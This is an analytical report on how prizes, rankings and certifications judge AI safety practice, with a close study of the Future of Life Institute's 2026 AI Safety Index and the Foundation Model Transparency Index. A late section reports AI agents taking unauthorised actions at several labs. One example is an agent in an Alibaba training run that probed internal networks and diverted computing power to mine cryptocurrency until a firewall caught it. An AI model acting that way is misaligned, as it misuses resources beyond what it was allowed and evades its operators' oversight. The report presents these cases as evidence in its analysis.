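# Prizes, rankings and certifications for AI safety practice: how they select and whether they select what works

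## How recognition schemes choose what counts as best practice

Companies that build AI systems differ in how they look for dangerous capabilities, who may stop a release and what they do after an accident. Customers, insurers and governments depend on this work but can't see most of it. Recognition schemes offer them a quicker way to judge it. These schemes include any prize, ranking, certification or showcase programme that singles out organisations or practices as good, and they were common in manufacturing, medicine and environmental regulation long before anyone applied them to AI. They can also influence firms that don't win, since those firms may copy the winners' practices and buyers may start to ask for them.

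Whether copying recognized practices does any good depends on how closely a practice's visible score tracks its effectiveness. The visible score is what judges can observe and count, such as documents, survey answers or test results. Effectiveness is how much the practice reduces the harm it targets. Judges can reward only the visible score, and they hope effectiveness comes with it.

### Four kinds of scheme

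A prize rewards a few winners chosen from entrants or nominees. A ranking publicly orders or grades organisations, usually without their having applied. For example, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades AI developers. A certification is an outside body's statement that an organisation, product or process meets a stated standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI systems. A showcase programme publishes selected examples, or admits selected members, as models for others. These are the usual arrangements, but individual schemes vary.

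| | Candidates | Evidence the judges see | Standard | Who pays | How a holder loses recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | Entrants and nominees | The entry, sometimes an interview or a site visit | Relative: the best of those who came forward | A sponsor, sometimes helped by entry fees | Rarely; an award for a past year normally stands |
| Ranking | Every organisation the ranker picks, willing or not | Public documents, survey answers, outside test results | Relative for places, absolute for grades against fixed criteria | The ranker, its donors or its readers | A lower place or grade in the next edition |
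| Certification | Applicants | Records, interviews and samples of work | Absolute: the applicant meets the standard or does not | Usually the applicant | Expiry, a failed follow-up audit, withdrawal |
| Showcase programme | Volunteers and invited organisations | A case description, often by the organisation itself | An entry threshold, or the organiser's judgement | The organiser, a government or the members | Lapse of membership, removal from the collection |

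A prize jury learns only about the firms that enter, and these are unlikely to be a random sample because some firms can spare the staff time for an entry more easily than others. A ranking can include firms without their consent, but the ranker has no right to inspect them on site and so relies largely on what they choose to disclose. Results also depend on whether the standard is relative or absolute. A relative standard produces a winner even in a year when every candidate is dangerous. An absolute standard can fail every firm or, if the bar is low, pass every firm, and in either case it doesn't help a buyer choose between two of them.

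### What a claim of "best practice" requires

"Best practice" has two meanings that people often confuse. The European Court of Auditors' *Best practice*, an entry in its audit guidance, defines the term as a method whose results are superior to those of other means "or that has become a standard way of doing something". A practice can become standard without being superior, for instance because everyone copied last year's prizewinner. Benchmarking, the business technique of comparing oneself with admired organisations, is similarly ambiguous. Alderman (2025) quotes a 1992 definition in which the comparison starts from organisations "recognized as representing best practice", so someone must have judged their merit before the comparison begins.

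Bretschneider, Marc-Aurele and Wu (2005), in *"Best Practices" Research*, asked what research design could justify calling a practice "best". The claim is comparative, so it requires comparing all the relevant cases, including the mediocre and bad ones. A sample may turn up a good practice, but how far anyone can trust the result depends on how the researcher drew the sample. The statistical methods they reviewed all need data on the whole field. Quantile regression estimates how factors relate to performance near the top of the distribution, while ordinary regression estimates how they relate to average performance. Iteratively weighted least squares refits a regression repeatedly, changing the weight of each case each time. Data envelopment analysis compares what each organisation produces from its inputs with what its most efficient peers produce.

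A jury that studies only the winners cannot tell whether a practice they share distinguishes them from the losers. Suppose that 10 of 40 firms have excellent safety records and that 8 of those 10 have a written safety policy. A jury that studies only the 10 will probably recommend written policies. If 24 of the other 30 firms also have one, the share is 80 per cent in both groups and the policy does not distinguish them. If only 6 of the 30 have one, the policy might help explain the good records, but rich firms might also both write policies and have good records for some unrelated reason.

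*Identifying Best Practices for WISEWOMAN Programs Using a Mixed-Methods Evaluation* (Besculides, Zaveri and colleagues, 2005) shows how much work it takes to compare high and low performers, even on a modest scale. WISEWOMAN is an American public programme that offers heart-disease screening and lifestyle help to uninsured women aged 40 to 64. The evaluation covered fifteen local sites, two high performers and one low performer from each of five projects. The performance score averaged five dimensions, and only one measured effectiveness in the narrow sense of changes over a year in blood pressure, cholesterol, weight and smoking. The researchers who visited the sites did not know the ranks, so reputation could not bias their observations. They obtained the ranks just before the last step, when they applied a decision rule. A practice counted as best if only high performers used it, and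 not if only low performers did. If both used it, the researchers looked for a difference in how the sites carried it out. If they found none, they called the practice best when more than two thirds of its users were high performers.

This design was better than those of most award juries because it hid the ranks and included poor performers. But with only fifteen sites, luck alone could produce a fair number of "best" practices under its decision rule. Ten of the sites were high performers, so two thirds is the average share of high performers to expect among sites using a useless practice. If two sites had taken up a useless practice at random, the chance that both were high performers would be 10/15 × 9/14, or 43 per cent.

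Finding good performers is also only the first step. *Identification of outliers and positive deviants for healthcare improvement* looked for sites in the American veterans' health system that were unusually good at avoiding overtreatment of diabetes, but its limitations section states that it did not establish what those sites did differently or whether others could adopt it. Veselý (2011), in *Theory and Methodology of Best Practice Research*, reviewed the field and found no agreed method. He recommended a clear statement of purpose, mixed research designs and attention to why a practice works.

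When nobody does this work, a practice can count as best simply because someone says it is. *The creation of 'best practice' software* (2006) describes how a small group of powerful actors defined an industry's "best practice" and had it built into business software. Users later rejected or changed those practices locally, but the vendor kept selling the original product.

### Picking the top scorer of nine

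Suppose now that the judges do see the whole field and choose the entry with the highest score. How good their choice is depends mainly on the correlation between score and effectiveness, r, which runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one).

Take nine developers and express both quantities in standard deviations from the mean. If score and effectiveness are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and the relation between them is a straight line with noise around it), then a developer whose score lies s standard deviations above the mean has an expected effectiveness of r × s. It remains to find the expected score of the winner. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the general formula, which for the highest of nine becomes

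9 ∫ x Φ(x)⁸ φ(x) dx ≈ 1.49

φ(x) is the density of the bell curve at x, Φ(x)⁸ is the chance that all eight rivals score below x, and the factor 9 accounts for the fact that any of the nine could win. The figure for ten is 1.54, according to the *EnvStats* documentation on RDocumentation.

The winner's expected effectiveness is therefore about 1.49 × r standard deviations above the mean, which is 0.45 at r = 0.3 and 1.19 at r = 0.8. On the same assumptions, the winner is less effective than the average developer about 32 per cent of the time at r = 0.3 and about 6 per cent of the time at r = 0.8. Adding candidates hardly helps. At r = 0.3, a tenth candidate adds less than 0.02 standard deviations, and it would take more than ten thousand candidates to match what nine give at r = 0.8. Organisers who want a better winner should spend money on a better measure before they spend it on attracting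 entries.

The calculation assumes that the nine are independent draws from one population, that the judges go strictly by score, and that the straight-line relation holds at the top of the range as well as in the middle. AI developers hire each other's staff and copy each other's policies, so independence is doubtful. The straight-line relation may also fail at the top, because a firm could get an extraordinary score by working on little except its score. The result is also relative to the average, so a firm 1.19 standard deviations above a dangerously low average may still be dangerous.

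### When the reward changes the work

The calculation also assumes that nobody behaves differently because a scheme exists, which is rarely a safe assumption. Reactivity, the change in an organisation's behaviour that measurement itself causes, can be good or bad, and Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled when to expect each. Their leading example was a proposal to pay American teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills in the tests. In the model, a person divides effort between a task that others can measure and one that they cannot, and willingly does some of each without a bonus. The effect of a bonus on the unmeasured task depends on whether the two tasks are substitutes, so that work on one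 makes the other harder, or complements, so that it makes the other easier.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. A safety team divides its time between writing its frontier safety framework (a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models) and monitoring its own systems for problems, work that outsiders don't see. Without an award, the team puts 4 units of effort into each. Each unit of writing prevents 1 unit of harm and each unit of monitoring prevents 3, so the team prevents 16 units of harm in total. Someone then introduces an award for the best framework.

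| | Writing (measured) | Watching (unmeasured) | Total effort | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No award | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Award, tasks are substitutes | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| Award, tasks are complements | 8 | 6 | 14 | 26 |

These figures come from solving a simple version of the model with quadratic costs. In the row for substitutes, the visible score doubles and the team works a quarter harder, but it prevents less harm. Judges who look only at the frameworks would see the same improvement in both of the lower rows. With these costs, an award does damage whenever a unit of watching is worth more than twice a unit of writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom derived the general condition and noted that, beyond that point, the ideal reward for the measured task can be negative.

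They also proved a stronger result for an extreme case, in which the job is worthless without the unmeasured task and effort on one task is a perfect substitute for effort on the other. The best contract then pays a fixed wage with no bonus. They used this to explain why home-renovation contracts so seldom reward finishing on time, because the owner also wants care and courtesy, which no contract can measure. They also cited research on electronics firms, where difficulty in measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff instead of using independent agents. This evidence is about employment contracts. Recognition is a weaker and vaguer reward than a commission, and whether it shifts effort noticeably has to be tested empirically because it can't be derived from the model.

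The theory also offers a remedy. An employer can assign measured and unmeasured tasks to different people, so that a bonus for the measured tasks does not draw effort away from the unmeasured ones. Similarly, a firm could assign one group to answer questionnaires and another to monitor its systems, although the two groups would still compete for one budget.

### When a certificate separates good firms from bad

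A certificate could in principle be useful even if it changed nobody's work, provided that only good firms found it worth getting. *Job Market Signaling* (Michael Spence, 1973) set out this condition for education as a signal to employers. In Spence's model, schooling can work as a signal even if it teaches nothing, because able people find it easier to obtain. For certificates, the condition is that certification must cost a good firm less than the benefit it brings, and a bad firm more.

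Suppose a certificate brings in extra business worth 100. A careful firm that already keeps the necessary records can get it for 60, while a careless firm would have to build its controls from nothing, at a cost of 140. Only the careful firm applies, so buyers can rely on the certificate. Then a consultancy starts selling ready-made documents that satisfy the auditor. The careless firm's cost falls to 80, both firms apply, and the certificate no longer distinguishes them. The same happens if costs stay the same but a government requires the certificate for public contracts, which raises its value to 200. So a certificate's success can make it uninformative, even if the audit doesn't change.

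How a scheme withdraws recognition matters because the threat of losing it is a cost that falls mainly on bad firms. Suppose a careless firm can fake the paperwork for 40. If follow-up audits catch it 30 per cent of the time and exposure costs it 250, its expected cost is 40 + 75 = 115, so faking pays only if the certificate is worth more than that. If no holder ever loses the certificate, the cost is only 40. The difference in cost between firms must also reflect how safe they are. If audits cost large firms less because they have compliance departments, the certificate separates large firms from small ones rather than safe firms from unsafe ones.

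### Telling visibility from effectiveness

Each of these mechanisms leaves evidence that an outsider could look for. The most direct is predictive validity, or how well a score predicts later outcomes that were not part of the score. Other evidence concerns decoupling, in which an organization adopts a practice on paper without changing its daily work.

| What to observe | If the scheme rewards visibility | If it rewards effectiveness |
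|---|---|---|
| Later harm among all candidates, winners and losers | High scorers do no better than low scorers of similar size and business | High scorers suffer or cause less harm |
| Work outside the criteria, after the scheme begins | It stagnates or shrinks while scored items improve | It holds steady or improves too |
| A firm publishes existing documents and changes nothing else | Its score jumps | Its score barely moves |
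| Unannounced checks | They give much worse results than announced ones | The two roughly agree |
| Firms with known serious failures | They obtain recognition easily and keep it | They fail to obtain it, or lose it |

None of these observations is decisive alone. Firms that look hard for incidents will find and report more, so self-reported counts can make the most careful firm look the worst. The outcome data should therefore come from someone other than the firms. A jump after publication is weaker evidence against a scheme that claims to measure only transparency.

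The small number of firms is the harder problem. If a researcher compared scores with later outcomes for nine developers and found a correlation of 0.3, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.45 to 0.80. The researcher could not tell whether the scheme picks slightly worse firms or very good ones. In a field this small, evidence from inside the firms is probably more informative, because an inspector with access can sample hundreds of decisions, alerts and test runs, including some that the published criteria do not mention.

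## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth edition of a report card on AI developers. The institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the first edition in 2024. In its short summary of the July 2026 edition, FLI writes that competition may reward profit over safety, so it makes safety practices visible and comparable to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". This plan can work only if the grades track how effective the practices are and companies care about their grades.

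### How FLI made the Summer 2026 edition

FLI first chose the companies based on their standing on the Arena leaderboard, a public ranking of AI models, on 11 April 2026 and on whether they were still investing in frontier systems. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. The nine companies selected were Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but FLI kept it for one more edition because of its continuing research.

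FLI's staff then gathered facts under 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, rewards for people who report flaws |
| Current Harms | 9 | Benchmark results, protection of safeguards and privacy, incidents, military work |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the company's published framework identifies, measures, treats and governs risk |
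| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans, controls and research for systems that match or exceed human abilities |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure and whistleblowing |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published model instructions, voluntary commitments, incident reporting, lobbying |

The four framework indicators come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that also publishes its own ratings. Most of the evidence was public: research papers, company policies, news reports and the system cards that developers publish with new models. FLI also emailed the companies a 35-question survey on 20 April, and five answered. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026.

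FLI sent the evidence the same day to seven volunteer reviewers, a mix of machine-learning professors and governance specialists, who each graded only the domains that matched their expertise. Each domain had a written grading scale. In Current Harms, for example, a B means rare moderate failures with serious harms "well-controlled", and a D means frequent failures with serious harms "poorly controlled". Reviewers could weight the indicators as they saw fit. FLI averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score. It quoted from the reviewers' reasons but kept individual grades confidential.

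This procedure implicitly gives indicators different weights. If a reviewer weighs everything within a domain equally, each framework indicator makes up 1/24 of the overall score and each Information Sharing indicator 1/60. Outsiders can't find out how far the reviewers departed from equal weights. They also can't tell whether a C means that every reviewer gave a C or that an A offset an F, so they can't judge how large a difference between two companies must be to be meaningful.

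| | Overall | Score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
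| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

FLI evidently rounds down, since it gave Anthropic a C+ (2.3) for a score of 2.66, which is closer to a B- (2.7). OpenAI therefore missed a C+ by 0.02. FLI seems to have made a mistake here, because it gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in its text. The 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is too small to show which is safer. The drop from Google DeepMind, in third place, to Meta is much larger, and FLI saw a similar divide in December 2025. The American Bazaar quoted FLI's Sabina Nong as describing "two clusters of companies", with the same three in front.

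### Four editions compared

| | 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- | D- |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |

Anthropic came first every time, and Meta climbed from last of six to fourth of nine. The changes at the bottom are harder to believe. DeepSeek's grade went from F to D and back to F within a year, and Z.ai's rose and fell in a similar way. Changes in the panel, the indicators or the available evidence seem at least as likely to explain these swings as real changes in the companies' safety practices.

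The last two editions are the easiest to compare because FLI kept all 35 indicators from December 2025. It then added two to Current Harms, one on major incidents and one on military use, so a company's grade in that domain could fall in July 2026 without any change in its conduct. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between the two editions. In the same months, its Grok chatbot produced sexualised images on a huge scale, FLI introduced an indicator for such incidents, and xAI failed to return the survey for the first time since the first edition. The published grades do not show how much each of these contributed to the fall. Because grades are rounded, a drop of a few hundredths of a point could have moved OpenAI from C+ to C.

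### What moves a grade

All five companies that answered the 2026 survey rank above all four that did not. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of this split would be 1 in 126. One reason for the split is that answering the survey is itself one of the ten Information Sharing indicators. With equal weights, going from no credit to full credit on one of those indicators adds about 0.07 to the overall score. That would have lifted xAI from an F to a D- and put Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai. Answering can also help a company by giving reviewers something to grade on subjects where it has published little.

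Still, a company can get a good grade without answering the questionnaire, and answering doesn't guarantee one. The response list that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published with its July 2025 edition shows submissions from OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI, but none from Anthropic, which came first in that edition. Zhipu AI got an F. Companies with more to show are probably also more willing to fill in a questionnaire, which may explain much of the 2026 split.

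In the evidence sheets, the entry on incidents for Alibaba Cloud includes a detailed survey answer about emergency drills and a round-the-clock duty roster, although FLI lists Alibaba Cloud among the companies that sent no survey. The answer may belong to another company or to an earlier edition of the index. If it misled a reviewer, it could easily have changed Alibaba Cloud's score by more than the 0.01 that separates the company from Z.ai.

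Publishing a safety framework has a similar effect. Five companies have one, and all five got better grades in that domain than the four that don't. xAI's framework earned a D, even though one reviewer called its thresholds "effectively non-binding" because it gives no one the authority to decide and no one the job of overseeing the decision. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, with no framework, got a D- for having safety teams and for signing an industry commitment. A weak framework was thus worth roughly one step on the scale. Better frameworks earned more, up to Anthropic's B-, but detail seems to have counted for more than firm commitments. Anthropic kept the best grade even though it had replaced a promise to pause development unilaterally with a promise to consider a pause depending on what competitors do. One reviewer said this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

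Reviewers rewarded companies for testing their models and reporting the results, whatever those results were. OpenAI treated its GPT-5.5 model as having "High" capability in biology and cybersecurity, and still shared the best grade for Risk Assessment. Meta reported that its Muse Spark model reached the "high risk" level for chemistry and biology before safeguards. This approach is sensible, because marking companies down for alarming results would give them a reason not to test. Publishing a benchmark score did not by itself count as a risk assessment. Z.ai reported that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2 per cent on a benchmark of finding software vulnerabilities, but FLI's staff noted that the score was unrelated to assessing risk, and the company got an F for Risk Assessment.

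OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing relates to its own use of a model before release. Outside testers had finished only after "some period of broad internal use". The index therefore recommended that OpenAI change the order, but it did not make the same criticism of competitors that had disclosed nothing on the subject. OpenAI still led the domain.

Incidents lower grades less consistently. Researchers whom FLI cites found that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in under two weeks, some 23,000 of them depicting children, and xAI got an F for Current Harms. Mistral also got an F, but mostly for poor benchmark results, and its one listed incident was the theft of its own source code and training data. Meta got a D-, and a reviewer cited a $375 million jury verdict against it in New Mexico for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms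 and endangering children. That verdict concerns Meta's social media business at least as much as its AI.

Anthropic's B- in this domain drew the most attention. The panel criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its Claude model and a strike on a girls' school in Iran. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied involvement, and its chief executive said he did not know how the military had used the system. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, called this the contradiction at the heart of the index. The B- is an average of nine items and could include a very low score on one of them, so it doesn't mean that the reviewers dismissed the report. But the allegation was unresolved, which made it a poor basis for either raising or lowering the grade.

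### Improvements "with relatively modest effort"

On the 2026 edition's website, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists how each company could improve its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some items would take more than modest effort. FLI wants xAI to build a substantial safety team, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore promises that could one day oblige them to stop development while competitors continue. FLI doesn't estimate how much risk any item would remove, so the last column below is this report's judgement, based on how the change would affect a company's daily work.

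| Requested change | Companies | Probable effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks of internal use before staff use a model widely | OpenAI | Reduces risk directly, and outsiders would see little of it |
| Tie dangerous test results to binding safeguards | xAI | Reduces risk directly, if someone enforces the rule |
| End leaders' power to override the internal safety group | OpenAI | Reduces risk when the group objects and leaders would have gone ahead |
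| Restore pause commitments | Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Potentially large, but both companies have already backed out once |
| Set measurable thresholds | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | Indirect: outsiders could check whether a company had crossed one |
| Arrange audits of the framework | Google DeepMind, Meta | Depends on what the auditor can see and whom it reports to |
| Publish a full framework and governance structure | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | Mainly visibility, until the document constrains a decision |
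| Establish and publicise a whistleblower policy | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | Mainly visibility, unless staff can use it safely |
| Improve safety benchmark results | Mistral | Unclear: better safeguards and training aimed at the test both raise the score |

The items that take the least effort to satisfy are mostly those that make a company more transparent. Any of the four companies without a framework could write one in the style of its competitors within weeks. Reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. FLI caught this decoupling of policy from practice only because journalists and former employees had made the cases public.

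A purely cosmetic framework would raise a company's score only slightly. If DeepSeek or Mistral copied xAI's framework and rose from an F to a D in that domain, its overall score would rise by at most about 0.2, and it would still have an F overall. To pass, a company would have to make cosmetic changes in several domains. That is possible, since Information Sharing and much of Governance also depend on documents, but reviewers seem to have resisted, to some extent, rewarding such changes. One dismissed the signed industry commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

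OpenAI would probably do more good by moving its risk assessment ahead of internal use than by producing any new document on the list. Companies use new models internally before outsiders can examine them, and a dangerous model can do damage during that period. But a reviewer working from public evidence would learn of the improvement only if OpenAI described it.

### Objections

The index grades companies on issues on which FLI campaigns. FLI's home page lists it beside "The Pro-Human AI Declaration" under the slogan "Fighting for a human future". One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which FLI organised and which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. Another covers lobbying on AI safety laws. FLI can answer that the reviewers do the grading and that, with equal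 weights, a single Information Sharing indicator moves the total by at most 0.07, so removing the statement would leave the broad order intact. That answer is less convincing for the index as a whole, because FLI also picks the topics, collects the evidence and invites the reviewers. An organisation with other priorities might not have included the existential safety domain, which six of the nine companies failed, and FLI acknowledges that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address the subject.

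Some of the reviewers are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur founded and leads Encode, which advocates AI regulation, and David Krueger founded an organisation called Evitable and calls the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous". FLI says it selected the panel for expertise and absence of conflicts of interest. A reviewer who is equally harsh on everyone lowers all the grades in a domain without changing the order, so the reviewers' campaigning casts more doubt on the letter grades than on the ranking. A reviewer who particularly dislikes one company could change the order, and confidentiality prevents anyone from checking for this. FLI could easily publish the spread of grades in each domain without naming anyone.

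Mistral objects that the framework does not suit open models, which anyone can download and modify. This is true of some indicators, such as the one on measures that stop customers from retraining a model to remove its safeguards. A developer can do little to prevent this once it has given the model away. But a company that releases open models can still publish a whistleblowing policy and test for dangerous capabilities before release. Testing is arguably more important for open models, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. A fair solution would be to adapt the few indicators that assume a hosted service. This might raise Mistral's grade somewhat, but it got an F in five domains, and most of the indicators in those domains apply to any developer.

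A more general complaint is that companies lose points for silence. FLI mostly concedes this, acknowledging that it has trouble distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice, that it can't verify companies' claims, and that it leaves out spending to protect models from theft because companies rarely disclose it. The December edition had already named limited disclosure as one cause of the gap between leaders and stragglers (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Reviewers also disagreed on how to treat silence. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers either.

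The penalty is still defensible, because a buyer or regulator who knows nothing about a company's safety work has no reason to assume that it is good, and a company with good practices could usually show some of them easily. This defence fits American companies better than Chinese ones, which answer to regulators through filings and assessments and have less tradition of publishing voluntary commitments. FLI therefore gave the panel a summary of Chinese rules, but it is impossible to tell how much this changed the grades.

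These weaknesses limit how the grades can be used. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* advised readers to use the index to compare how vendors govern themselves, since the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use. That seems right, though the index compares only the visible part of their governance.

### Has the index changed what companies do?

FLI's 2026 findings describe many changes in practice but attribute none to the index. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks, which FLI itself places in the run-up to compliance deadlines in the United States and the European Union. Meta is the strongest case for an effect of the index, since it had ranked near the bottom and then published a much more detailed framework in April 2026. But its leadership also changed, after which reviewers noticed a different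 attitude to risk. The new laws and new leadership would explain the timing as well as a wish for a better grade would.

One change that could not have happened without the index was more companies answering its survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had ignored the survey in July 2025 but answered it in 2026, giving FLI information that some of them had not published, including details of whistleblowing arrangements. xAI did the reverse, so the net gain was two companies. This is evidence that the index can get companies to disclose information, but it does not show whether anyone at these companies worked differently afterwards.

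The pause commitments are evidence on the other side. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped theirs while FLI was grading them twice a year, and three of the four still took the top three places. Reputational pressure of this strength was evidently not enough to make them keep a burdensome promise. They might have weakened their commitments further without it, but there is no comparison group to show this.

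### The ranking and the agent incidents of 2026

From July to September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, for instance by running programs or using websites. FLI had closed its evidence on 3 June, so these disclosures could not have influenced the grades. They therefore seem to offer a test of the index's predictive validity.

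The four companies hold the top four places in the index. If four disclosures had fallen at random among nine companies, the chance of hitting exactly the top four would again be 1 in 126. Taken naively, the result seems to count against the index, because it suggests that a good grade predicts trouble.

The trouble with this reading is that the public sees only disclosed incidents, and their number is the product of four quantities: how much work the agents do, how often they overstep, what share of cases the company notices, and what share it makes public. Suppose a careful company runs its agents for 10 million hours, with one unauthorised action per million hours. It notices 80 per cent of them and discloses them all, which makes 8. A careless company runs its agents for 1 million hours with three such actions per million. It notices 30 per cent and discloses a third of those, or 0.3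 on average. The careless company's agents misbehave three times as often per hour, and most likely the public hears nothing about them. (The numbers are invented.)

Both distortions probably apply here. FLI selects companies partly for capability, and more capable agents get longer and less supervised tasks, so the leaders' agents have had more opportunity to overstep. The leaders also have the best grades for Information Sharing and, if those grades are accurate, should disclose more incidents.

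A case from before the cut-off suggests that lower-ranked companies have the same problem. During a training run at Alibaba, an agent began probing internal networks and diverting computing power to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. A firewall detected this, not the research team. The public knows about it because the researchers described it in a paper, and FLI's reviewers gave Alibaba Cloud credit for having "properly addressed" it. If the researchers had left it out, Alibaba Cloud would have had a cleaner record and possibly a better grade.

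The incidents therefore don't show whether the ranking is right. But a buyer who took first or second place as assurance that a company had its agents under control would have been wrong within months. FLI never offered that assurance, and its highest grade was only a C+. A researcher who wanted to learn whether better grades go with fewer unauthorised actions would need incident rates per hour of agent work from all nine companies, based on a shared definition of an incident and a search of the logs by someone outside the companies.

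## Scores based on what AI companies publish

The AI Safety Index depends on a panel whose individual grades are secret. Three other projects score companies on dozens of small items and publish each score with a reason, so a reader who disagrees can look up the relevant passage. All three rely almost entirely on what the companies have written, so a company can raise its score by writing more, even if nothing else changes.

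### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large AI model that developers can adapt to many uses. Since 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored the companies that build such models on how much they disclose. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point.

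Thirty-four indicators concern what goes into a model, such as training data, human labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and how the company releases it, and 36 concern what happens once people use it. All count equally, so a company gets the same credit for disclosing how much water it used in training as for publishing a risk evaluation. Only ten indicators come under the two headings for the model's risks and the safeguards against them.

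A company earns a point for disclosing something specific, whether or not the practice it discloses is good. Under the 2025 rules, a company that doesn't know how much energy its training used can get the point by saying so and naming the cloud provider that does know. If a contract forbids disclosure, the team generally awards the point as long as the company is clear about the contract.

The team contacted 23 companies and asked each to report on all 100 indicators. Seven agreed. The team wrote reports for six others that it considered too important to omit, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined and were left out of the index, so refusing protected some companies from a low score but not others. Two team members scored every item independently and agreed on 89.4 per cent of them. Each company saw its provisional scores and could contest them or add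 disclosures, which raised scores by 9.7 points on average. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points at this stage.

IBM came first with 95, the highest score in any edition. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, got 72, and AI21 Labs got 66. No other company reached 50, and xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14.

### Why the average rose and fell

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025. It rose in 2024 because the team asked companies to write reports, and they disclosed something new on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2023 the team had used only information that was already public.

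The fall is harder to interpret because several things changed at once. Of the 100 indicators, 9 stayed the same. The team adapted 36 from earlier ones and wrote 55 new ones, partly to cover newer subjects such as synthetic training data and partly to stop rewarding useless answers. A company could previously get a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. Four companies also entered the index for the first time, and they averaged 21.5. Companies cooperated less as well. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, 30 per cent of those contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74 per cent.

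Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. Their average score fell by only five or six points, to about 49, so roughly two thirds of the drop in the overall average came from the change in which companies the team scored. Among the nine, IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37.

Some of the decline is real, because companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed a year earlier. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs no longer gave the size of its training data. Meta still said which chips it had used, but not how many.

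### Effort and the crowded middle

Wan and colleagues conclude that scores depend considerably on how much effort companies put in. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six that didn't averaged 25. Companies that agree to write a report may already be more open, so the team also compared the two groups on six indicators it could check without a company's help, such as whether anyone can download the model. The report writers averaged 4.6 points out of 6 and the others 3.5. The report writers' average was therefore 1.3 times the others' on these indicators, compared with 2.2 times on the full scores. This suggests that general openness explains only part of the gap, but the test is weak because it uses only six indicators, most of them easy.

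IBM's result shows how much effort can help. Almost all its answers follow the format of the sample answers that the team had sent out, but they still contain real information. IBM disclosed that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, and it was the only company to publish a risk evaluation that outsiders can reproduce. A company can also do fairly well without writing a report. Anthropic didn't write one and came fourth with 46, although its staff engaged extensively with the team after seeing the company's provisional scores.

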